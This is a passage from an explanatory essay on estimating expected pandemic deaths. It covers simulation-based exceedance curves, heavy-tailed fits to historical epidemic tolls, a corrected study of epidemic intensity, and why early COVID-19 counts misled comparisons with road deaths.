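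1. **Frequency.** The program draws the gap between influenza pandemics from a distribution based on the historical record, with an average of about 30 years. Coronaviruses like the one that caused SARS appear about once every nine years. Those like MERS, which passes from camels to people, cause at least 15 spillovers every three months.
2. **Spillover.** The program picks a starting country using maps of animal hosts, environmental conditions, social conditions and past outbreaks. Asia has about a third of the risk for influenza and 93% for MERS-like viruses. One person there is infected.
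3. **Spread.** Each simulated virus has its own incubation period, fatality rate and reproduction number, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For influenza the reproduction number is usually close to 2. For MERS-like viruses it is always below 1, so every chain of infection dies out. The program then moves forward one day at a time through thousands of local populations linked by flights and commuting.
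4. **Response.** Countries detect the outbreak and act against it at different speeds, depending on an index of how well prepared they are. Control measures start after 4 to 12 weeks for influenza and 10 to 32 weeks for SARS-like viruses. An influenza vaccine takes at least 180 days and may never arrive.
5. **End.** The epidemic is over when nobody is infected any more.

Small differences between simulated pandemics can greatly change the number of deaths. One that begins in Canada kills 12 million people, while one that begins in Türkiye kills 83 million. Their initial reproduction numbers are close, at 1.68 and 1.72, and vaccination begins at about the same time in both. But an epidemic shrinks only when the reproduction number is below 1, and control measures lower it to 0.99 in the first pandemic and only to 1.05 in the second. The second virus is also more than twice as likely to kill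 the people it infects.

Madhav and colleagues combined such runs into 100,000 simulated years. Each is a separate version of next year, so the population and medicine are roughly those of today in all of them. They added together the deaths from all epidemics that began in the same simulated year, and counted all the deaths from a multi-year pandemic in the year it began.

To build an exceedance curve, the modellers sort the years from deadliest to mildest and divide each year's rank by 100,000. The 1,000th deadliest year, for example, has 68 million deaths, so the chance of at least that many deaths in a given year is 1%.

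### The simulated toll

The average over all the simulated years is 2.5 million deaths from respiratory epidemics. Influenza accounts for about 1.6 million of these and coronaviruses for 890,000. The total can be rebuilt from the chapter's breakdown by size:

| Deaths | Share of simulated events | Average deaths | Contribution to the yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80,000 | 93% | a few hundred | under 1,000 |
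| 80,000 to 8 million | 2.3% | 3.4 million | 78,000 |
| 8 to 50 million | 3.1% | 23 million | 713,000 |
| 50 to 100 million | 0.8% | 70 million | 560,000 |
| 100 to 200 million | 0.48% | 140 million | 672,000 |
| Over 200 million | 0.14% | 330 million | 462,000 |
| Total | | | about 2.5 million |

Events that kill more than 50 million people are 1.4% of all events but cause 68% of the deaths. The chapter calls the rows "events", but their shares of all events match its yearly probabilities almost exactly (e.g. 4.5% for more than 8 million deaths). So each "event" seems to be the total for one simulated year, which is why multiplying across a row gives deaths per year.

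Most years have far fewer deaths than the average of 2.5 million. Four in five have fewer than about 530, and nine in ten have fewer than 1,400. Only 5% or 6% of years reach the average, but a 20-year event kills 5.6 million people. Someone who lived through ten ordinary years might wrongly conclude that the estimate was thousands of times too high, because those years would not include the rare outbreaks that cause most of the deaths.

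Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of an event at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, or once every 33 to 50 years. They used the 6.5 million deaths that governments had reported by the end of 2022 and a second version of their simulations that counts only deaths likely to be reported. The Global Burden of Disease estimate of 18.0 million COVID-19 deaths should be compared with the main curve instead. On that curve, the yearly chance is 4.2% for 10 million deaths and 2.9% for 22 million, so this comparison also gives around 3%.

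Separate simulations cover viral haemorrhagic fevers, which in the chapter include Ebola, Marburg and Nipah. Expected deaths are 26,000 a year worldwide, about 1% of the respiratory figure. These viruses kill a larger share of the people they infect but spread less easily. The average again depends on very large outbreaks. In sub-Saharan Africa, where 72% of the deaths occur, about half of the simulated deaths come from events that kill a million people or more.

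### The comparison with endemic infections

Madhav and colleagues note that their estimate for future respiratory epidemics, an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, is close to the roughly 2.4 million deaths a year from endemic lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia.

They also warn against reading too much into the match, because epidemic deaths come in rare spikes. In most years, epidemics kill at most a few thousand people, while the other cause kills millions.

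The 2.4 million is an estimate of past deaths, based partly on death records, while the 2.5 million is an average over simulated years. Both are uncertain, but nobody can check the average against next year's deaths, because most of the deaths in it come from a few simulated pandemics deadlier than any in living memory.

Madhav and colleagues conclude from the same comparison that planning for severe epidemics deserves at least as much effort as planning for endemic disease, because sudden spikes may do more economic damage. This conclusion does not follow from the death tolls, because equal averages do not show how many deaths a given amount of planning would prevent in each case.

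### How far to trust the simulations

The estimate has been influential. For example, the Lancet commission report *Global health 2050* used it to judge the size of pandemic risk. But outsiders cannot rerun it because the model code is proprietary, though some of the supporting data are public. Six of the seven authors work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose biosecurity business ran the simulations. Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust, though none of this shows that the figure is wrong.

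The published confidence intervals are of limited help because they measure only how much the results depend on which simulated years were drawn, not whether the assumed fatality rates or frequencies are right. To calculate them, the modellers took 1,000 samples of 10,000 years each from their 100,000 simulated years and measured how much the results varied. For the toll with a 1% yearly chance, the interval is 58 to 80 million deaths, which seems much more precise than current knowledge of pandemics allows. The modellers gave no interval for the 2.5 million average because a narrow one would convey "false precision".

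Madhav and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they leave out many pathogens. The omissions include HIV, wholly unknown viruses, insect-borne diseases such as Zika and dengue, and bacterial diseases, including antibiotic-resistant ones. Adding them would certainly raise the total. But the total is a lower bound only if the figures for influenza and coronaviruses are not too high, and the omissions don't show whether they are.

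Some of the assumptions do look pessimistic. In the influenza simulations, control measures reduce the reproduction number by only 3% to 10%. The unusually mild influenza seasons of 2020 and 2021, which followed the measures taken against COVID-19, suggest that people can reduce transmission much more when they are frightened enough. The paper acknowledges that the response to a massive pandemic might be far stronger than assumed, but also that society might collapse, which would make the death toll far higher.

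The tests of the model mostly check how well it simulates the spread of a known virus. When the modellers entered the characteristics of the 2009 influenza virus, the simulated epidemics in most countries peaked within a few weeks of the real ones. This is good evidence for the model's simulation of travel and transmission, but it provides little evidence about how often a virus that could kill 100 million people will appear, which affects average deaths per year much more.

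The sensitivity tests are also hard to interpret. Disease Control Priorities lists the reproduction number, the timing of control measures and the timing of vaccines as strong influences on the size of an outbreak. But in the accompanying table, only the reproduction number has a strong effect (a correlation of 0.41), while the correlations for the two timings are close to zero.

The most detailed criticism comes from REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that has accused international agencies of overstating pandemic risk. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) reviewed the 2023 version of Madhav and colleagues' estimates, which had the same headline figures. It mistakenly treats the combination of rare events and a high yearly average as an anomaly. Rare events can produce a high average if they kill enough people, as in the invented country, where a 0.5% chance of 2 million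 deaths produced most of the average.

REPPARE's other main objection is more serious. Events that kill over 100 million people account for about 45% of the simulated average, but no respiratory pandemic is known to have killed that many. The 1918 influenza came closest, and its toll would be between 87 and 433 million if scaled up to the 2020 population. But REPPARE points out that most of its victims probably died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and antibiotics can now treat many of these.

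An older model by Madhav supports this point. The AIR model, which Fan and colleagues relied on, estimated that a 1918-type virus would kill 21 to 33 million people today, with a return period of 100 to 200 years. On the 2025 curve, events with those return periods kill 68 to 110 million people, and a toll of 22 million recurs every 35 years on average. Some increase is reasonable, because the newer model adds coronaviruses and corrects for under-reporting. Still, a threefold difference between two models with the same lead modeller is a better guide to the uncertainty than the published intervals.

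The estimates of 720,000 and 2.5 million are not independent. The first used Madhav's earlier work to calibrate its curve, and Dean Jamison is an author of both.

The estimate for haemorrhagic fevers can be checked against at least some history. The simulations give an 8.1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. REPPARE notes that only one outbreak has come near that size, in West Africa from 2014. If the chance had been 8.1% in each of the past 50 years, we would expect about four such epidemics, and the probability of seeing at most one would be about 8%. This is weak evidence that the estimate is too high. Madhav and colleagues would reply that the risk has been rising, in which case the earlier decades should count for less.

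### An average from historical records

A much simpler method is to average past deaths instead of running simulations. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, applied it to a historical dataset of epidemics compiled by Marani and colleagues. He spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over the years it lasted, allowed for some under-reporting, and divided by the world population at the time. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year. With the 2021 population of 7.95 billion, this would be 2.28 million deaths a year.

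Grilo ranks that toll sixth among the causes of death in 2021. Anyone with a spreadsheet can do the calculation, which is an advantage over the proprietary model. But the calculation assumes that a person today is as likely to die in an epidemic as a person was in 1918.

Grilo's choice of a later starting year cuts the average by a factor of eight. From 1500 to 2023, the average is 0.236% a year, equivalent to nearly 19 million deaths in 2021. That figure includes the epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, and Grilo assumed that the records for those centuries miss most of the deaths. He considers the earlier years less informative, which seems right, since no population as large and isolated as that of the Americas remains.

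Grilo's 2.28 million is close to the simulations' 2.5 million. The agreement is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because the two figures cover different diseases and both depend heavily on how they treat events like the 1918 influenza. The annexes in Disease Control Priorities list reported deaths from six respiratory epidemics since 1918, scaled to the 2020 population. These deaths average between 0.8 and 3.6 million a year over 1900 to 2023, depending on the estimate of the 1918 toll. The five epidemics after 1918 together average about 100,000 a year.

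Road crashes kill about 1.3 million people a year, which is within the first range and far above the second figure. Which hazard kills more people on average therefore depends mainly on how many people a pandemic like that of 1918 would kill now and how often one occurs, and there has been only one in the past century or so.

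## Why the historical record can mislead

The past century or so has had only one pandemic on the scale of 1918, which is very little evidence about how often such pandemics occur. People who compare epidemics with everyday hazards usually use a much shorter record, often ten years or less. The exceedance curve from Madhav and colleagues lets us estimate how much a record that short is likely to miss.

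### What a ten-year record leaves out

In the simulations, years in which respiratory epidemics kill more than 8 million people supply about 97% of expected deaths. Any given year has a 4.5% chance of being one of them. The chance that ten years in a row include none is

0.955¹⁰ = 0.63

So if the simulations are right, about five ten-year records in eight leave out nearly everything that makes up the average. Longer records do better, but even a century has a good chance of missing the very largest pandemics:

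| Deaths in the year | Share of expected deaths | Yearly chance | Chance that 10 years include none | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 8 million | 97% | 4.5% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Over 50 million | 68% | 1.4% | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| Over 100 million | 45% | 0.6% | 94% | 74% | 55% |

A ten-year record with no year above 8 million deaths would average about 80,000 a year, roughly a thirtieth of the true average of 2.5 million. About half of such records would have no year above 80,000 deaths, and those would average around 400 a year.

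A ten-year record can also overstate the risk. A single year with 70 million deaths raises the ten-year average to at least 7 million. One year with 25 million raises it to at least 2.5 million, and Madhav and colleagues estimate a 23% chance of such a year within a decade. So roughly three in four ten-year records understate the risk, and most of the rest overstate it.

Road deaths don't have this problem. They change so little that almost any ten years since 2000 will give about the same average.

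The calculation assumes the simulated curve is correct, and that curve may well be too pessimistic. But a much lower estimate leads to the same conclusion. Fan and colleagues estimate that severe influenza pandemics have a 1.6% chance of occurring each year and account for about 94% of expected deaths. On those figures, 85% of ten-year records would include no severe pandemic.

Real outbreak data show a similar pattern. Madhav and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of cases in serious outbreaks of animal origin over three periods: 1970 to 1995, 1970 to 2010 and 1970 to 2020. Each time they added years, the average outbreak became larger and the tail (the largest 1%) became longer and heavier. They had found the same for filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg, in the 2023 version of their work. They suspect both that the early, smaller samples missed outbreaks that were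 possible all along and that outbreaks really were getting worse. Better testing makes the trend harder to interpret, since it finds more small outbreaks and also more of the cases in large ones.

However, Madhav and colleagues think past data give acceptable estimates of future risk for diseases that come back every season, such as seasonal influenza.

### Power laws and averages that do not settle

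How badly a short record misleads depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. Adult height has a thin tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Many kinds of disaster behave more like a power law, in which the probability of an event of size *x* or more falls in proportion to

*x*^(−α)

Here α is the tail exponent. An event ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, which is a hundred times if α is 2, ten times if α is 1, and about three times if α is 0.5. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail. Some statisticians instead use the tail parameter ξ = 1/α, which is larger for heavier tails.

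The exponent also determines whether there is any average to estimate. Take an invented disease with α = 0.5, so that an epidemic a hundred times as deadly is ten times as rare, and suppose for simplicity that its epidemics come only in these sizes:

| Deaths | Share of epidemics | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 |
| 10 million | 0.9% | 90,000 |
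| 1 billion | 0.09% | 900,000 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the row above it. If the table went on forever, the average would be infinite.

The average death toll per epidemic of this disease keeps growing as more epidemics are recorded. A typical set of 10 epidemics has nine of the smallest size, which kill 1,000 people each, and one that kills 100,000, for an average of 10,900 deaths. A typical set of 100 also includes one that kills 10 million, which raises the average to about 110,000. With 1,000 epidemics, the average is 1.1 million. More data about road crashes bring the average closer to a fixed value, but a longer record of this disease mostly gives more time for an enormous epidemic to occur.

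The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance (the usual measure of spread) is infinite, so the sample mean settles down only slowly, with large jumps along the way.

### Seventy-two epidemics since 429 BC

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb looked for this behaviour in 72 epidemics that had each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. They used the midpoint where sources gave a range of death tolls. The median death toll was 76,000, and the mean was 4.9 million, more than 60 times as high.

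The Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV account for 82% of the total deaths. The Black Death alone, with 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39%. Without it, the mean falls from 4.9 million to 3.0 million deaths per epidemic.

One test of whether epidemic deaths have a finite mean uses the largest epidemic's share of all deaths. If the mean is finite, that share should shrink towards zero as the number of epidemics grows. After 72 epidemics, it is still 39%.

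Their main estimate comes from the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for whatever lies above a threshold. With a threshold of 200,000 deaths, the chance that one of these epidemics kills at least *x* people is

(1 + ξ(*x* − 200,000)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale (about 1.17 million deaths in their fit) and ξ sets the weight of the tail. For very large *x* this is a power law. They estimated ξ at 1.62, which corresponds to an exponent α of about 0.62. Far out in the tail, then, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare.

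A value of ξ above 1 means an infinite mean. The estimate is 1.62, but its standard error is 0.52, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, and 25 epidemics cannot rule out a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show that the mean is finite, but they argue that the variance would still be infinite, so sample averages would remain unreliable. They also repeated the fit 10,000 times after changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times after dropping between one and seven epidemics. The results consistently indicated an infinite mean.

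Deaths cannot really have an infinite mean, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb allow for this in three steps:

1. They set the largest possible toll at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, and stretch the scale with a logarithm so that this ceiling moves out to infinity. The stretching hardly affects any toll on record. The Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million.
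2. They fit the curve to the stretched tolls, for which an infinite mean makes sense.
3. They convert the result back into ordinary deaths, which gives a finite mean.

For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the adjusted mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. Including smaller epidemics lowers the adjusted mean to 7 million and the recorded mean to 4.9 million.

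The 7 million figure depends a good deal on epidemics far worse than any in history. With the fitted exponent, halving the ceiling to 3.85 billion deaths would lower the adjusted mean for the larger epidemics by about a quarter, although the Black Death killed less than a twentieth of that number. Cirillo and Taleb describe the method's estimates as rough.

The figure is also per epidemic, so it cannot be compared directly with yearly road deaths. Dividing the total toll of all 72 epidemics by the 2,448 years gives about 143,000 deaths a year, roughly a ninth of the number killed on the roads. However, the world had far fewer people for most of that time, so Cirillo and Taleb's table also scales each toll to roughly the present population. On that basis, the 72 epidemics killed 6.1 billion people, or 2.5 million a year, almost twice as many as road crashes do.

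Two outbreaks of plague, the Black Death and the plague of Justinian, account for 81% of the scaled total. Without them, the total drops below 500,000 deaths a year. So whether the epidemic toll ranks above that of road crashes depends on how fair a guide to the future two outbreaks that began before 1400 are. The scaled total matches Madhav and colleagues' 2.5 million only by coincidence, because their simulations leave out bacterial diseases such as plague.

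Cirillo and Taleb reject any comparison of epidemics with car accidents or falls because of the heavy tail. They want planners to prepare for extremes instead of averages, as Dutch engineers did when they set the height of dykes by estimating the highest sea levels. This is good advice about dykes and probably about pandemics. But their adjusted mean, combined with a yearly rate of epidemics, could be compared with other causes of death. The heavy tail would make the comparison very uncertain and rules out using the raw historical average, but the comparison would still be meaningful.

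### A lognormal curve for the same epidemics

The infinite mean may also be an artefact of the curve that Cirillo and Taleb chose. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, fitted the same 72 tolls with a truncated lognormal distribution. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Corral's is truncated to start at 1,000 deaths, like the data.

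In the fitted lognormal, an increase of one standard deviation on the log scale multiplies the death toll by about 37, so the largest epidemics still dominate the total. But unlike the power law with ξ above 1, the lognormal has a finite mean, and its tail eventually falls faster than that of any power law.

The lognormal curve fits all 72 epidemics well, whereas a plain power law fits acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths. Corral then drew artificial sets of 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal and ran the same tests on them. The artificial data behaved like the real data. In particular, the largest event's share of the total fell slowly and did not reach zero, even though the fitted lognormal has a finite mean. That test therefore cannot show that the real distribution has an infinite mean.

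The estimated exponent also changes depending on where the tail starts, whereas in a true power law it should stay about the same. Corral's estimate of α rises from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000, and to more than 1 for the highest starting points. A lognormal distribution produces this kind of rise.

Some of the evidence is more favorable to Cirillo and Taleb. For the 21 deadliest epidemics, the lognormal does not fit significantly better than the power law, which is simpler because it has one fewer parameter. But the test gave the same result on artificial lognormal data, for about 23 events on average, so it cannot distinguish the two curves. Corral also acknowledges theoretical reasons, based on how contagion spreads, to expect a power law. He claims only that the data are insufficient to show which curve is correct, not that the lognormal is.

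For tolls within the range of history, it makes surprisingly little difference. Eighteen of the 72 epidemics killed at least a million people. Both fitted curves give a probability that an epidemic of that size reaches some higher toll:

| Final toll of at least | Share of the 18 epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb's curve | Corral's lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| 100 million | 6% | 8% | 8% |
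| 1 billion | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The curves nearly agree up to 100 million deaths and begin to part only where there are no data.

The methods differ mainly in the mean they give, because the mean depends heavily on the part of the curve that nobody has observed. When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral asked what final toll to expect, purely as a mathematical exercise. The average of the 18 historical epidemics gave 21 million. The lognormal gave 109 million, which he thought "exaggeratedly large", and a power law with α below 1 gave infinity. On the fitted values, more than half of the 109 million comes from hypothetical epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. The Global Burden of Disease study later estimated the toll for 2020 to 2023 at 18.0 million, close to the simple historical average, but one pandemic is little evidence of which method is better.

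If the power law is right, the average death toll of past epidemics is not an estimate of expected deaths, and any figure for expected annual deaths depends on the assumed maximum toll. Comparing whole exceedance curves or the worst plausible outcomes would then be safer. If the lognormal is right, epidemics have a finite expected death toll that can be compared with road deaths, but 72 epidemics are far too few to estimate it. Neither distribution supports comparing only deaths from last year or the past ten years. Corral says that lognormal risks "can be enormous" and accepts that the power law is the more cautious choice for risk management.

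Corral's more damaging criticism is that the list of epidemics is incomplete. It includes only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but about one epidemic every two years after 2000. Medieval Europe surely had smaller epidemics during those seven centuries, and Corral names ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb's check, which removed epidemics at random, cannot correct for this because smaller epidemics are more likely to be missing than the worst ones.

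Gaps in the historical record make the mean toll per epidemic too high, since most of the missing epidemics were probably small. The gaps affect average deaths per year much less, because adding a few dozen epidemics of 10,000 or 20,000 deaths would hardly change a total of 351 million. This is another reason to prefer yearly figures when comparing epidemics with other causes of death.

### Epidemics since 1600, ranked by intensity

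A better list became available the following year, when Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They had the duration and death toll for 182. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105 they knew only the start and end dates. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and new treatments ended many later epidemics, and they wanted to see how diseases behave without medical intervention. They also excluded ongoing epidemics, such as HIV.

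Instead of total deaths, they measured intensity:

intensity = deaths ÷ (duration in years × world population at the start)

The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 32 million people, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. Intensity was chosen as the measure because the pace of deaths determines how well hospitals cope. It also has no fixed upper limit, so the analysis did not need Cirillo and Taleb's ceiling.

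The first of the method's two parts is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the epidemic intensities above 0.001 deaths per 1,000 people per year, which today would mean about 8,000 deaths a year. About 38% of the epidemics were above that threshold. The fit gave ξ = 1.40, or α of about 0.71, which implies a slightly thinner tail than Cirillo and Taleb's but still an infinite mean. The curve follows the data over almost four orders of magnitude, and changing each historical intensity at random by up to 50% made little difference to the fit.

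Second, they let the number of new epidemics change over time. A constant rate would have been a poor assumption, because the number varied ninefold over the period and reached 12 in one year. To estimate the present-day risk, they combined the curve from 1600–1945 with the number of epidemics that began between 2000 and 2019.

COVID-19 illustrates the calculation. At the time of Marani and colleagues' study, governments had reported about 3.5 million deaths in 72 weeks, an intensity of 0.33 deaths per 1,000 people per year. On the fitted curve, a new epidemic has about a 2.6% chance of being at least that intense. The published results imply about three new epidemics a decade, so the yearly chance is about 0.3 × 2.6%, or 0.8%. The study's exact figure is a return period of 129 years, with a 95% interval from 120 to 140.

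That interval covers very little of the real uncertainty. Replacing reported COVID-19 deaths with the Global Burden of Disease estimate of 14.89 million for 2020 and 2021 gives an intensity of about 0.95 and roughly doubles the return period on the same curve, to about 260 years. Using the estimate is arguably fairer, because historians' figures for older epidemics are also estimates of total deaths.

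Because the curve has an infinite mean, it gives return periods but no finite figure for expected annual deaths unless someone adds a ceiling on the death toll. Marani and colleagues' results therefore cannot show on their own whether epidemics kill more people on average than road crashes.

### The correction of 2023

Marani and colleagues' original figures were much more alarming than the corrected ones. The page for their dataset, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), includes revised code that "corrects an error". The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023.

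| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Return period at COVID-19's intensity | 59 years | 129 years |
| Return period at eight times COVID-19's intensity | 209 years | 523 years |
| Return period at the 1918 influenza's intensity | 400 years | about 880 years |
| Chance in a 100-year lifetime of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 38% | 17% |

The correction made all the return periods a little more than twice as long. The original ones imply six or seven new epidemics a decade between 2000 and 2019, while the corrected ones imply about three. Code that counted two years' epidemics as one year's would have this effect. The fitted curve did not change, so neither did the evidence for a heavy tail.

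The last row of the table is easy to misread. Marani and colleagues originally described the 38% in their summary as the chance of living through a pandemic "similar to COVID-19". It actually applies to a hypothetical COVID-19 with eight times as many deaths, their estimate of what might have happened if nobody had tried to control the disease. For the intensity that COVID-19 really had, the corrected return period of 129 years gives a chance of

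1 − (1 − 1/129)¹⁰⁰ = 54%

The corrected 17% therefore does not mean that most people will never see another COVID-19.

Gavi's *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold*, an article from the international vaccine alliance, repeats both original figures: a yearly chance of about 2% for a pandemic with an impact like COVID-19's, and a lifetime chance of 38%, which it presents as following from the first. But the two figures are for epidemics of different sizes. A 2% yearly chance comes to 87% over 100 years.

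The old figures are still easy to find. The copy of the study on PubMed Central, a widely used free archive, has the original text. The copy in the University of Padua's repository has the corrected text and return periods, but the summary box on its first page still gives 38%.

### Why estimates for COVID-19 differ

Marani and colleagues' corrected estimate for an epidemic like COVID-19 is about 0.8% a year, well below Madhav and colleagues' 2–3%. Before the correction, the two estimates looked close enough to support each other.

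Part of the difference is that Madhav and colleagues rank epidemics by total deaths, while Marani and colleagues rank them by intensity, which also depends on how quickly the deaths occur. If one epidemic kills 8 million people in a single year and another kills 8 million over four years, their totals are equal, but the first is four times as intense. A slow pandemic such as HIV has a very large death toll but a modest intensity. Total deaths are the right basis for comparing epidemics with other causes of death over a long period, and intensity is more useful for planning hospital beds.

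The two studies also used different data and methods. Marani and colleagues extended a statistical curve based on the sizes of epidemics of many kinds of disease, all before 1945. Madhav and colleagues considered only influenza and coronaviruses, and simulated how each virus would spread in today's world of dense cities and air travel.

These differences don't all shift the estimates in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The disagreement also extends beyond COVID-19. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza, lasting three years, would kill about 130 million people today. Madhav and colleagues' curve gives a return period of between 200 and 333 years for that many deaths, compared with Marani and colleagues' 880 years.

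The past few years cannot show which estimate is better, because a decade without an event like COVID-19 is likely under both. The chance of such a decade is 74–82% under the higher estimate and 93% under the lower one.

A longer record offers a modest test of the higher estimate, Madhav and colleagues' 4.5% yearly chance of a respiratory epidemic that kills more than about 10 in every 10,000 people. At that rate, we would expect five or six such epidemics in the 124 years from 1900 to 2023. There were two, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, while the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 fell below that threshold. If the yearly chance had been 4.5% throughout, the probability of at most two would be about 8%.

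The simulations also produce large epidemics more often than medium-sized ones. In them, a year has a 2.3% chance of between 80,000 and 8 million deaths and a 4.5% chance of more than 8 million. Of the seven influenza pandemics since 1700 that Fan and colleagues list, only one was above the equivalent of 8 million deaths. Faster travel may have made medium-sized pandemics rarer and large ones more common, and Madhav and colleagues think the risk has been rising. Without such a change, 4.5% is probably too high.

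## Why contagious deaths differ from independent accidents

Epidemic death tolls vary far more than road deaths, largely because one infection can cause others, whereas a fatal crash in one town does not make a crash in the next town more likely. Past death counts are therefore a better guide to future deaths from road crashes than from epidemics.

### Road deaths and chance

Suppose that a country of 330 million people averages 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly the American figure. Each person then has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying on the road in a given year. If the deaths are independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of another, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of its mean:

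√40,000 = 200

If only chance changed the total from year to year, it would fall between 39,600 and 40,400 in about 95% of years, so last year's count is a very good forecast of next year's. A year with 1,000 extra deaths would be five standard deviations above the average, which chance should produce about once in 3.5 million years.

Real road deaths are less regular than this, because drivers share weather, fuel prices and police. *COVID Lockdowns, Social Distancing, and Fatal Car Crashes* describes how American road deaths per mile driven rose in the spring of 2020, even though traffic fell. *Using a Safe System Framework to Examine the Roadway Mortality Increase* counts 3,735 road deaths in New York State over 42 months and finds that the toll was 16.5% higher in the COVID-19 era than before it. If the two periods were equally long, the increase was about 285 deaths, while chance alone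 would typically produce a difference of about 60.

So even road crashes are not fully independent. But the shared causes changed New York's total by only a sixth, and the extra crashes did not cause more crashes.

### An outbreak that doubles every week

Now compare a steady hazard that kills 100 people a week with an outbreak that kills one person in its first week and twice as many in each week after that:

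| Week | Outbreak deaths that week | Outbreak deaths so far | Steady hazard's deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 300 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 500 |
| 7 | 64 | 127 | 700 |
| 8 | 128 | 255 | 800 |
| 9 | 256 | 511 | 900 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 4,095 | 1,200 |

At the end of week 7, the steady hazard has killed more than five times as many people as the outbreak. In week 8 the outbreak overtakes it in weekly deaths, and by the end of week 10 it has killed more people in total.

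The delay between infection and death makes the early count even more misleading. Suppose people die exactly three weeks after they catch the disease. By the end of week 7, the 896 people who will die in weeks 8 to 10 (128 + 256 + 512) have already caught it. Even if nobody else caught the disease, the death toll would rise from 127 to 1,023.

If an outbreak caused one death in its first week and weekly deaths kept doubling, it would kill more than a billion people by week 30. Growth would slow long before then because many people would be immune or would have started avoiding each other. If weekly deaths halved instead, the outbreak would kill about two people in total. The first week's count is the same in both cases, so comparing an outbreak with a steady hazard requires the growth rate as well as the count.

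### COVID-19 and influenza in March 2020

On 9 March 2020, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that influenza had killed 37,000 Americans the year before and that nothing had shut down because of it. He added that the new coronavirus had so far caused 546 confirmed cases and 22 deaths in the country. He was comparing a full year of estimated influenza deaths with counted COVID-19 deaths from the first few weeks of an outbreak. Eight weeks later, the American COVID-19 death count was about 65,000. It had doubled between 11 and 12 times, or about once every five days on average.

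John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, made a more careful comparison in STAT, a health news site, on 17 March. A reader's comment below Gelman (2020), *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, quotes the calculation. If 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths. Ioannidis added that this toll would be indistinguishable from noise in the yearly estimates for influenza-like illness.

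Although a 0.3% fatality rate was a reasonable guess at the time, it was unreasonable to assume that only 1% of the population would be infected. A new virus that spreads easily and to which few people are immune will infect more than 1% of the population unless people contain it. If 60% were infected, the same fatality rate would give about 600,000 deaths. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* reports that COVID-19 has directly killed more than a million Americans.

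*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) explains that Ioannidis's article set the figure of 10,000 deaths beside a scenario of 40 million to show how little anyone knew, not to make a prediction. That is a fair reading of the article, but the low scenario still depended on something stopping the epidemic so early.

Specialists also underestimated the growth that month. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 18 American experts in modelling infectious disease answered a survey on 16–17 March. They were asked how many cases the country would have reported by two dates later that month:

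| Date | Experts' 80% interval | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
| 29 March | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |

Some of the rise came from wider testing, so infections probably grew more slowly than reported cases. The experts' interval for a date less than a week away was still too low. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) instead assumed that the recent pattern of growth would continue, and forecast a further rise in confirmed cases, with wide uncertainty.

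Total deaths also gave no early warning in Italy. *How Large Was the Mortality Increase Directly and Indirectly Caused by the COVID-19 Epidemic?* examines 4,433 Italian municipalities, where mortality was lower than in previous years until the end of February 2020. Between 1 March and 15 April, 77,339 people died there, 52% more than the roughly 50,800 expected.

### When a small count is reassuring

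Many outbreaks never grow at all. If the reproduction number, *R*, is below 1, each round of infection is smaller on average than the one before. One introduced case then leads to a limited number of cases on average, counting the first:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

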